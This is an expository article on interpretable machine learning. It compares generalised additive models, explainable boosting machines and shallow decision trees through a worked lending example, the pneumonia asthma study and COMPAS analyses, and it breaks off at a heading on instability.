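# Additive models, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours as reference models for explanation

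## The three models and what interpretable means

Generalised additive models, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours are supervised machine learning methods, which means they learn from past cases whose outcomes are already known. Researchers often cite them as interpretable models, meaning (loosely) models that a person can read or follow. *Annexe 2*, a table of algorithmic techniques from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes how interpretable each one is. The three work quite differently and lend themselves to different explanations. An additive model gives a sum of contributions, a tree gives a path of conditions, and k-nearest neighbours gives a set of similar cases. "Interpretable" may not mean the same thing for all three, partly because the word has several meanings.

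### A lender's records

Google's *Supervised Learning*, an introductory course page, likens an example to a row in a spreadsheet. The features are the values a model uses to make its prediction, and the label is the answer it has to predict. A row with both is a labelled example, and a collection of labelled examples makes up the training data. Training means building a model from those rows. The model can then predict the label for a new, unlabelled row.

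Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) express this in symbols in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. The training data are n pairs (x, y), where x is a list of feature values, y is a label, and some unknown process connects the two. A learning algorithm takes the pairs and returns a function f that approximates this process, and f(x) is the prediction for the input x. The task is classification if the labels are categories and regression if they are numbers.

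Suppose a lender has records of eight past applicants, each with two features (income in thousands and number of late payments) and a label that shows whether the person repaid.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Late payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | default |
| B | 25 | 3 | default |
| C | 30 | 1 | default |
| D | 35 | 0 | repaid |
| E | 45 | 2 | default |
| F | 50 | 0 | repaid |
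| G | 60 | 1 | repaid |
| H | 70 | 1 | repaid |

A new applicant, Q, has an income of 42 and one late payment, and is hard to classify. No single income cut-off sorts all eight records correctly, because D repaid on an income of 35 and E defaulted on 45. Q's income lies between theirs. The number of late payments doesn't decide the case either, since of the three past applicants with one late payment, C defaulted and G and H repaid.

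The law can also require lenders to explain their decisions. As Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues note in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give their reasons for denying a loan, and European data protection law gives people a limited right to meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions.

### The three models

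A generalised additive model (GAM) scores a case by adding up one term for each feature:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₘ are the values of the m features, and each fᵢ is a shape function, a curve or step function that gives the amount one feature adds to the score. The amount a feature adds for a particular applicant is its contribution, so Q's score is the constant plus the contributions from the income of 42 and the one late payment. Training finds the shape functions. For a yes-or-no decision, the lender converts the score into a probability or compares it with a threshold.

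A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether income exceeds some cut-off. A case starts at the top (the root), and each answer determines the next question until the case reaches an end point (a leaf), which holds the prediction. The training algorithm chooses the questions, and in a shallow tree every path from the root to a leaf has only a few of them.

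Training a k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) model is little more than storing the labelled examples. Given a new case, the program finds the k stored cases closest to it and returns their most common label, or their average if the labels are numbers. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) defines the two-class version with an odd k, so that the vote cannot tie. Someone has to choose the distance measure that determines which cases are closest. For example, whether a new case Q is closer to stored case D or stored case E depends on how large a difference in income counts as much as one late payment.

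### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that papers repeatedly call models interpretable without defining the word, and sets out to distinguish its meanings. Part of what people want, Lipton argues, is transparency, which is some understanding of how the model works. Transparency has three senses: a person may understand the entire model, its components or the algorithm that trained it.

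Simulatability concerns the entire model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. In the lender's case, a loan officer with pencil and paper would start from 42 and 1 and reach the same answer as the computer. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range could still include both a ten-step and a ten-thousand-step calculation.

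The definition also conflates the size of the model with the work involved in one prediction, as Lipton noticed. In decision trees, size can grow much faster than the work per prediction. A full tree with three levels of questions has 15 nodes (7 questions and 8 leaves), and each prediction uses three of the questions. With ten levels the tree has 2,047 nodes, far too many to hold in mind, yet a prediction still takes only ten questions. A person could work out Q's result on the larger tree in a minute or two and still have very little idea of what it predicts for anyone else.

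Guidotti and colleagues measure both quantities for each family of models. For a single prediction, they count the coefficients that influence it in an additive model, the conditions along the path in a tree, or the neighbours retrieved in k-NN. For the whole model, they use the number and magnitude of all the coefficients (with an allowance for nonlinear terms and interactions), the number of rules and the depth of the tree, or the number of stored cases and the effort of comparing them. On the lender's records, k-NN with k = 3 would score three on the local measure and eight on the global one. At a large bank, the global score could be in the millions while the local score remained three.

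A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. Lipton's example is a node in a medical decision tree that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Because the inputs must also be meaningful, some models that use anonymous or heavily engineered features don't qualify. Income and late payments would be acceptable inputs, but a column named V17 that the bank's software had computed from thousands of transactions would not, however simple the rest of the model.

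Lipton warns against accepting this sense of transparency blindly, because a part can have a clear meaning and still be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk (a GAM in which every shape function is a straight line), the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. This is probably because people at high risk get vaccinated more often, so vaccination predicts higher risk when the model lacks those features.

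Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning procedure rather than the model it produces. For linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface (how the error changes as the weights change) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the training methods for deep neural networks were demonstrably powerful but had no such guarantee, so nobody could promise in advance that they would work on a new problem. Lipton adds that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

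*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, uses these terms differently. It treats them as nested levels, so every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A single cut-off on V17 is trivial to simulate, although nobody can say what the input means. A tree with two questions is easy to simulate even if no one understands the search procedure that produced it. The nesting is more plausible in the survey because it defines algorithmic transparency, the lowest level, as the user's ability to follow how a model gets from input to output, which depends much more on the trained model than on the training. Lipton's separate senses seem better for comparing models as different as these, since a model may have one kind of transparency and lack another.

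### Whole models, parts and predictions

Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretability, starts from the more practical question of how much of the model a person can interpret. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees or linear regressions with very few features, and hesitates even there. When a model is too large to take in at once, a person can still interpret parts of it, such as one coefficient in a regression with hundreds of features or one rule in a huge list. Some approaches also make single predictions interpretable. For a tree, the explanation is the series of decisions that led to the leaf, and for an image classifier that works like k-NN, it is the k most similar images.

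These scopes partly match Lipton's senses. An entirely interpretable model is close to one that is small enough to be simulatable, and interpretable parts are close to decomposability. Interpretable predictions resemble the kind of simulatability that depends on how much computation one prediction takes. Algorithmic transparency has no counterpart on Molnar's list, which covers only trained models.

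A global explanation describes the whole model, and a local one describes a single prediction. If the lender refuses Q, Q will want a local explanation of what in the application led to the refusal. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats late payments in general needs a global one. Guidotti and colleagues regard the two as ends of a spectrum, since an explanation can also cover a group of similar cases.

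How much someone can learn about the rest of a model from a local explanation depends on the type of model. *ML interpretability* (Räz 2024), a paper in the philosophy of science, compares linear models with trees on this point. In a linear model, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. In a tree, however, behaviour in one region of the input space carries no information about behaviour in another, so Q could understand the path to Q's own leaf perfectly and learn nothing about the other leaves.

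### Inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation

A model is inherently interpretable if its structure serves as the explanation of its predictions. According to Molnar, this is decided by the choice of learning algorithm, which has to restrict its search to models of a readable form. In post-hoc explanation, someone trains a model, possibly one that nobody can read directly, and then applies a separate method to explain it. One global method is permutation feature importance, in which an analyst shuffles the values of one feature among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. LIME, a local method, explains a complicated model's prediction for one input by approximating its behaviour near that input with a simple model.

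This approach lets people keep an accurate model and still get an explanation, but the explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may misdescribe how the model reached its prediction. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the lender's). Lipton worries that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

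The boundary between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability is not firm. Molnar describes an analyst who explains a linear regression by multiplying each feature value by its coefficient and subtracting that feature's average effect in the data. The results are Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features and which textbooks usually class as post-hoc. So the same numbers can count as a reading of the model's own structure or as the output of an explanation method.

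### Explanation styles

An explanation style is the form that an explanation takes. Binns and colleagues used the phrase in experiments on how fair people find automated decisions, including loan decisions. One of their styles listed the inputs and the influence of each, and another showed a similar case from the training data. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared feature-based, rule-based, example-based and counterfactual explanation styles in a study where 288 people each judged eight loan requests.

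The structure of each model corresponds to a style of explanation. Guidotti and colleagues link these styles to familiar kinds of human reasoning: attribution for additive models, deduction for rules and trees, and reasoning from past cases for k-NN.

| Explanation style | Model with that structure | What Q would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of contributions | Generalised additive model | The amount that an income of 42 adds to the score and the amount that one late payment adds |
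| Path of conditions | Decision tree | The questions that applied to Q, in order, with Q's answers |
| Set of similar cases | k-nearest neighbours | The past applicants closest to Q, with their outcomes |

An explanation style can be used with models other than the one whose form it shares. LIME can attach a sum of contributions to almost any model, and Barceló and colleagues distinguish two ways to explain k-NN, a "data perspective" that identifies the neighbours and a "feature perspective" that identifies which of the applicant's own values mattered. A counterfactual explanation, the remaining kind in Cau and Spano's study, is a nearby input that receives a different prediction, such as an applicant identical to Q except for a slightly higher income. It does not mirror the structure of any of the three models, and one can search for it in all three.

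## Generalised additive models: a prediction as a sum of contributions

The standard definition of a generalised additive model includes the step that turns the score into a prediction:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here E[y] is the expected value of the label for a case with these feature values. If the lender codes repayment as 1 and default as 0, E[y] is the probability p that the applicant repays. The link function g converts the expected value to the scale on which the contributions add up. For a label such as a house price, g can leave the value as it is. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is the logit, or log-odds, g(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced this class of models and preferred the logit to adding up probabilities directly, because a sum of arbitrary curves can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Log-odds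 can take any value, and a score s converts back to a probability through p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

If the shape functions are straight lines and the link is the logit, the model is a logistic regression. In general, the shape functions may bend, jump or level off. An analyst can plot each one on its own graph, and these graphs, the constant and the link function together define the entire model.

### The lender's model

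Suppose the lender uses the shape functions below. The numbers are stipulated for illustration, and no algorithm fitted them to the eight records.

| Term | Value | Contribution to the log-odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 0 |
| Income (thousands) | below 32.5 | −3 |
| Income (thousands) | 32.5 or more | +1 |
| Late payments | 0 | +1 |
| Late payments | 1 | +0.5 |
| Late payments | 2 or more | −2 |

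Q, with an income of 42 and one late payment, scores 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. If the lender accepts anyone with a positive score (a probability above 0.5), Q gets the loan. The same rule classifies all eight past applicants correctly, which no single income cut-off could do. E's income of 45 raises the score, but the two late payments bring it down to −1.

The contributions add in log-odds and not in probability. Compare what one late payment fewer would do for Q and for C, who has an income of 30 and also one late payment:

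| Applicant | Score now | Probability now | Score with one late payment fewer | Probability with one late payment fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1.5 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| C | −2.5 | 0.08 | −2.0 | 0.12 |

Both scores rise by 0.5, which multiplies both applicants' odds of repaying by about 1.65. But Q's probability of repaying rises by six percentage points and C's by four, and an applicant who started with a probability of 0.50 would go to 0.62. A lender who wants to describe the effect of late payments in one statement that is true for every applicant has to use odds or log-odds, which few applicants are used to.

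A contribution also needs a baseline, because the lender could add 1 to every value of a shape function, subtract 1 from the constant, and make the same predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) sets the baseline by shifting each term so that it averages zero over the training data, and adjusting the constant to keep the predictions the same. On the lender's eight records, this makes the constant −0.44, and Q's contributions become +1.5 for income and +0.44 for the late payment. The total is still 1.5, but each contribution is now measured relative to that term's average over past applicants.

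Step-shaped functions like the lender's are common because most software divides continuous features into bins. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that a model built from such functions can be converted into a decision tree with at most one level per feature. The paper's remark concerns sparse models, and the lender's is sparse enough, since two income bins and three late-payment bins give six leaves. With 20 features of ten bins each, the full tree could have 10²⁰ leaves, while the additive model would need only 200 numbers and a constant.

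### Fitting by backfitting

The best curve for income depends on how much of the outcome late payments already account for, and the reverse is also true. Hastie and Tibshirani deal with this by backfitting, which estimates one curve at a time while holding the others fixed. For a numerical label it goes as follows:

1. Set the constant to the average label and every shape function to zero.
2. Pick a feature. For each training case, take the label and subtract the constant and the current contributions of all the other features. The remainder is the partial residual.
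3. Smooth the partial residuals against the chosen feature. The resulting curve is that feature's new shape function.
4. Move to the next feature, and keep cycling until the total squared error stops falling.

The smoother in the 1986 paper was a running line, which fits a short straight line to the cases around each point and uses the line's height there as the smoothed value. According to the paper, a spline (a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly) should do as well or better but require more computation. In *Generalized Additive Models, Cubic Splines and Penalized Likelihood*, Hastie and Tibshirani later used cubic splines in the same procedure and showed that it then maximises a penalised likelihood, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises roughness in the curves.

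Fitting yes-or-no labels requires an extra loop, because a label of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, which cannot be smoothed. The procedure, local scoring, uses each case's label y, current score s and probability p to compute a working label, z = s + (y − p) / (p(1 − p)). For example, applicant G has a score of 1.5 in the lender's model and repaid, so G's working label is 2.72. If G had defaulted, it would have been −3.98. The program backfits an additive model to the working labels, weighting each case by p(1 − p), then recomputes the scores and repeats the process until the fit stops improving.

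Hastie and Tibshirani restricted the model to a sum mainly to avoid smoothing over many features at once. With many features, even the nearest cases are far from the point in question, so their average is a poor estimate of the value there. Smoothing along one feature at a time keeps enough cases nearby. Hastie and Tibshirani also noted that the additive form makes each variable's contribution easier to interpret.

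### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model whose shape functions come from a very large number of small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in *InterpretML*, an open-source Python package. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the training procedure in detail.

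The program first sorts each continuous feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. It then grows a shallow tree on the first feature alone, multiplies the tree's predictions by a small learning rate, and adds the results to that feature's contribution in each bin. Next it computes the residuals, meaning the errors that remain, and grows a tree on the second feature to predict them. After the last feature, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

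Each step changes the shape functions only slightly. In the lender's records, we can code repayment as 1 and default as 0, fit those numbers directly, and start from their average of 0.5. A tree that splits income at 32.5 puts A, B and C below the split, with an average residual of −0.5, and the other five applicants above it, with an average of +0.3. At a learning rate of 0.01, the shape function for income becomes −0.005 below the split and +0.003 above it. We then fit the tree for late payments to the remaining residuals. If it separates applicants with two or more late payments from those with fewer, it adds about −0.005 for the first group and +0.0017 for the second.

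An EBM takes the features in turn and fits each new tree to a single feature, whereas ordinary boosting lets each new tree pick whichever feature reduces the error most. Each tree changes the model so little that the order of the features hardly matters. Because each tree uses only one feature, the sum of all the trees is still a sum of one-feature functions, and after training the program can replace the trees with one lookup table per feature. Training is somewhat slower than for comparable methods, but a prediction takes only a few lookups and an addition.

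### Neural additive models and interaction terms

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) replace each shape function with a small neural network that receives only one feature, and train all the networks together. Each network has one input and one output, so an analyst can plot the whole relationship, and it matters little that the network may be unreadable inside. Ordinary networks produced curves that were too smooth for data with sudden jumps, so they designed a hidden unit whose output can change steeply. They also point out that an additive model is interpretable only if its features are, which is again Lipton's condition for decomposability. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) treat splines, boosted trees and neural networks as interchangeable components of one additive structure, though the choice affects how hard some explanations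 are to compute.

An additive model can also include terms for pairs of features. The usual name for such a model is GA²M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Caruana and colleagues first fit the best model without pairs, then rank all pairs by how much of the remaining error each explains, and keep the top few. They choose how many to keep by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out data). An analyst can plot a pairwise term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour for the contribution. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) acknowledges that pairwise terms sacrifice some interpretability for accuracy, because heat maps are harder to read than curves. EBMs can also include three-way terms, but according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) the global explanation does not display them, so the graphs no longer show the whole model.

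*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) also loosens the additive structure, by giving each feature several small predictors and a gate that weights them according to the context. The same income could then contribute different amounts for two applicants, so no single curve would describe income's contribution.

### The pneumonia study

The best-known use of these curves is in medicine. In the mid-1990s a large US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

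The researchers still decided against the networks. Caruana and colleagues recount that a less accurate method, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had produced it. The researchers assumed that the networks contained the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it. They chose logistic regression because they had no way of finding out what else in the networks might need repair.

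Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later. The dataset has 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and 46 features, including age, medical history, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. They trained on 70% of the patients and tested on the rest.

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
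| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA²M | 0.857 |

These differences are small. The logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it used age and other continuous features in ranges that medical experts had drawn up. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA²M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so most of its lead over logistic regression seems to come from shaping the curves freely. More importantly, the GA²M did at least as well as the random forest and, unlike the random forest, can be inspected.

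The GA²M had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. The asthma term lowered the risk score, as the rule had. An expert can repair this by setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not shift the average score. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds that the rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody knew about those patterns at the time.

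Some graphs revealed oddities in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered normal rates as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients.

Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get. It needs repair before a hospital uses it to choose treatments. The graphs cannot show whether the term is an error, because they describe correlations. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, argues more generally that even a fully transparent prediction model gives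 no causal understanding without a separate causal framework.

The repair has limits. The data contain little information about how patients with asthma would have fared without intensive care, so an expert who redraws the curve has to rely on judgement. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as making no difference, which doctors don't believe either. The problem was also easier to notice because everyone involved already knew that asthma was dangerous. The age curve has an unexpected jump at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether it came from how doctors treat very old patients or from the fitting. The case is good evidence that readable curves let experts catch patterns that contradict what they know, but much weaker evidence that experts would catch a harmful pattern that looked plausible.

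### What a sum cannot express

Suppose that either of two drugs cures a disease, but they cancel each other out when a patient takes both. The patient recovers if they take exactly one drug. This is the logical function exclusive-or, which no additive model can represent. Let a be 1 if the patient takes the first drug and 0 otherwise, define b in the same way for the second drug, and let S(a, b) = β₀ + f₁(a) + f₂(b) be the score.

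- S(0,0) + S(1,1) = S(0,1) + S(1,0), because both sides equal 2β₀ + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1).
- Exclusive-or needs both scores on the right to be above some threshold t and both on the left to be at or below it, so the right side would be greater than 2t and the left side would not, which is a contradiction.

The proof relies only on the contributions being added, so better smoothers, more trees, larger networks or more data would not change the result. A sum with a threshold can still handle "both" and "at least one". The lender could set the threshold high enough that an applicant needs both favourable features to reach it, or low enough that either is sufficient.

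Milder versions of the problem occur in real data. In the pneumonia model, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest. One curve for age plus one step for cancer cannot reproduce this, so the GA²M needed a pairwise term. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, say that most real-world functions of several variables are not sums of one-variable functions, and that neural additive models share the limitation. That is probably true if the representation must be exact, but an approximation is often good enough, and plain additive models do well on many tabular benchmarks.

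### Dividing the credit

Pairwise terms solve the exclusive-or problem, but they also allow the same scores to be explained in different ways. Suppose the lender's software adds a table for the combination of income and late payments. It could put −3 in every cell for incomes below 32.5 and +1 in every other cell, and set income's own shape function to zero. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but in Q's explanation income would now contribute nothing and the combination of income and late payments would contribute +1.

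Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how misleading this can get. Let X₁ and X₂ be features with values 0 and 1, and let D be +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Then:

X₁ AND X₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(X₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(X₂ − 0.5) − 0.25D

X₁ OR X₂ = 0.75 + 0.5(X₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(X₂ − 0.5) + 0.25D

The interactions "and" and "or" can each be written as two one-feature effects plus a multiple of exclusive-or, and the two multiples differ only in sign. An analyst who looked only at the pairwise table could therefore see "and" in one model and "or" in another even though the two models make identical predictions. Lengerich and colleagues found contradictions of this sort in models they trained on real datasets.

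Their remedy, purification, moves as much as possible out of the pairwise terms. The algorithm subtracts the average of each row and column of a pairwise table from its cells, adds it to the matching one-feature term, and repeats until every average is zero. It then centres the one-feature terms by moving their averages into the constant. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses the same procedure before plotting effects. Predictions stay the same, and the result is unique for a given distribution of the data. But the averages depend on how common each combination of values is, so two hospitals with the same model and different patients could get different purified curves.

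Correlated features raise a similar difficulty even without interaction terms. If the lender records both annual and monthly income, and the monthly figure is always a twelfth of the annual one, Q's +1 for income could be assigned entirely to the annual figure, split equally between the two, or split as +3 for annual and −2 for monthly. All three models make the same predictions for everyone. Hastie and Tibshirani wrote in 1986 that the best additive fit is unique as a whole, but that the individual functions may not be when the features depend on one another. They thought this less of a problem for people who only want predictions.

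When features are merely correlated, the data often favour some ways of dividing the prediction among them only slightly over others, so the division depends heavily on the training algorithm. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida with a label for whether they reoffended. It compared a standard EBM, which cycles through the features in a fixed order, with a variant in which the only difference was that each new tree used whichever feature reduced the error most. The variant's overall prediction loss was less than 0.5% higher. Race had a clear effect on the score in the standard EBM but almost none in the variant, probably because stronger features that correlate with race had absorbed its effect. An auditor who saw only the variant's graph for race might wrongly conclude that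 the data contained no racial disparity.

The same correlations make the asthma term harder to repair. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated feature and retraining the model changes the remaining curves. If a hospital deleted the asthma column and retrained, part of the asthma effect could reappear in the curve for chronic lung disease. Editing the asthma term in the trained model leaves the other curves unchanged.

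### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang and colleagues then compared nine ways of fitting an additive model on ten datasets. The four best (EBMs, one-split trees from the XGBoost package, splines, and a method called FLAM that penalises changes in the curve) had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves often differed. On COMPAS, the spline model's predicted risk of reoffending rose steeply with length of stay, while the FLAM model's did not rise at all. Their AUCs were 74.3% and 74.2%, so an auditor could not choose between them on accuracy.

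Outside knowledge can sometimes show whether a feature of a curve reflects a real pattern in the data. In a dataset of intensive-care patients, the EBM showed a sharp drop in the risk of death where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. Doctors often don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflected how the data came about. The spline could not bend sharply enough to follow it and distorted the curve over the whole range from 300 to 600. The EBM also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

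Jumpier curves are not necessarily more accurate. Chang and colleagues tested the curves' accuracy by keeping the real features but generating new labels from a known additive model, so that they could compare each fitted curve with the true one. Each algorithm did best when the labels came from a model of its own type. When the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline, the tree-based methods still drew an abrupt jump at 225. Chang and colleagues also scored each algorithm by its worst result across the different label-generating models, on a scale from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best. FLAM averaged 54, the XGBoost trees 52, EBMs 38 and splines 35.

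Chang and colleagues nonetheless recommend tree-based models as the most trustworthy overall. Their case is reasonable for finding anomalies in data, but the EBM comes first in their final ranking partly because they favour spreading credit over many features, which someone who wants a short explanation might not. Neural additive models can also perform about equally well with different curves. Agarwal and colleagues trained two versions on the intensive-care data, one with standard units and one with their steeper units. The curves were visibly different, but both versions had an AUC of about 0.829.

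Error bars help with part of this. The usual way to get them for EBMs is to retrain the model many times on resampled data and see how much each curve moves. This is slow and, according to Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, has only a heuristic justification. They change the boosting procedure to take a moving average of the trees instead of a sum. With that change, they can prove what the curves converge to and compute a confidence interval for each shape function. The amount of computation for the intervals depends on the number of bins, not on the number of cases.

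The intervals estimate how much the curve would change if someone collected new data and trained the same kind of model again. They do not cover the choice of algorithm, which caused the disagreements on COMPAS. The proofs also assume that the true relationship is additive and that each true curve has a limited slope. A sudden drop in risk at a treatment threshold breaks the second assumption, so the guarantee does not cover the jumps that made tree-based curves attractive to Chang and colleagues.

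## Shallow decision trees: a prediction as a path of conditions

A decision tree model makes its predictions with a single tree, whereas an explainable boosting machine uses thousands of small trees only during training. Each node above the leaves tests a condition, which in most trees is whether one feature is above some threshold. The depth is the largest number of conditions on any path from the root to a leaf. A leaf predicts the most common label among the training cases that reached it, or their average if the labels are numbers.

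Molnar, in *Decision trees*, writes the model as a sum over its L leaves:

f(x) = c₁·I(x ∈ R₁) + c₂·I(x ∈ R₂) + … + c_L·I(x ∈ R_L)

Each R is the region of feature values that leads to one leaf, each c is that leaf's prediction, and I equals 1 if the case lies in the region and 0 if it doesn't. Every case lies in exactly one region, so only one term contributes to its prediction, even though the formula looks like an additive model. The explanation of a prediction is the list of conditions that put the case in its region, joined by "and".

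### Choosing the questions

The best-known way to train a tree is CART, which Breiman, Friedman and colleagues (1984) set out in *Classification and Regression Trees*. It looks for questions that separate the labels, and it usually measures how mixed a group of cases is by the Gini impurity:

G = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_K(1 − p_K)

Here p₁ to p_K are the shares of the K labels in the group. Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, explain the number as an error rate. If someone labelled a random case from the group by guessing in proportion to these shares, G is the chance that the guess would be wrong. It is 0 when all the cases have the same label, and with two labels it is at most 0.5. The algorithm then works as follows:

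1. For each feature, consider a threshold between every two neighbouring values in the data.
2. For each threshold, divide the cases into two groups and average the groups' impurities, weighting each by its share of the cases.
3. Keep the split with the lowest weighted impurity.
4. Repeat the procedure inside each group until the group is pure, has too few cases, or has reached a depth limit.

This algorithm is greedy. At each node, it chooses the best available split without checking whether a different one would lead to a better tree after later splits, and it never revises its choice.

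Minimising impurity can favour useful splits that minimising errors would miss. We can adapt an example from Therneau and Atkinson to the lender. Suppose 80% of the applicants at a node repaid, and a split produces one group in which everyone repaid and another in which 54% did. Both groups still predict repayment, so the number of errors stays the same, even though the split separates out a group of very safe applicants. The weighted impurity falls from 0.32 to about 0.22, so the split is an improvement by CART's criterion.

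### Two trees from the same eight records

Four of the lender's past applicants repaid and four defaulted, so the impurity at the root is 0.5. There are ten possible splits, seven on income and three on late payments. Splitting income at 32.5 puts A, B and C, who all defaulted, in a pure group and leaves one default among the other five applicants. The impurity of that group of five is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the weighted impurity of the split is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.2. Splitting income at 47.5 gives the same weighted impurity, because all three applicants above the threshold repaid and only one of the five below it did. The other eight splits give weighted impurities between 0.33 and 0.47.

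The greedy rule therefore has two equally good roots to choose from, and they lead to different trees. With a depth limit of two, the program asks one more question on the mixed side:

| | Root at 32.5 | Root at 47.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf after one question | 32.5 or less: default (A, B, C) | Above 47.5: repaid (F, G, H) |
| Next question for everyone else | Two or more late payments? | One or more late payments? |
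| Leaf if yes | Default (E) | Default (B, C, E) |
| Leaf if no | Repaid (D, F, G, H) | One of each (A, D) |
| Past applicants classified correctly | 8 | 7 |
| Prediction for Q | Repaid | Default |

One tree predicts a loan for Q and the other predicts a refusal. A third question could separate A from D by income and make the 47.5 tree correct on all eight records, but that tree would still predict a refusal for Q.

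The second question in the 47.5 tree also involves a tie, because splitting the five lower-income applicants at 32.5 would reduce the impurity by as much as splitting them on late payments. With the split at 32.5, Q would share a leaf with D, who repaid, and E, who defaulted. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation of a widely used Python package, explains that when classes are tied in a leaf, its classifier predicts the one with the lowest index. So if the lender had coded default as 0 and repayment as 1, Q would be refused because of the coding.

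Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, points out that when neither of two features is related to the outcome, a greedy search is more likely to pick the one with more distinct values, because its extra possible splits give it more chances to appear useful. Some later algorithms avoid this by using a statistical test to choose the feature and only then looking for a threshold.

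### Instability

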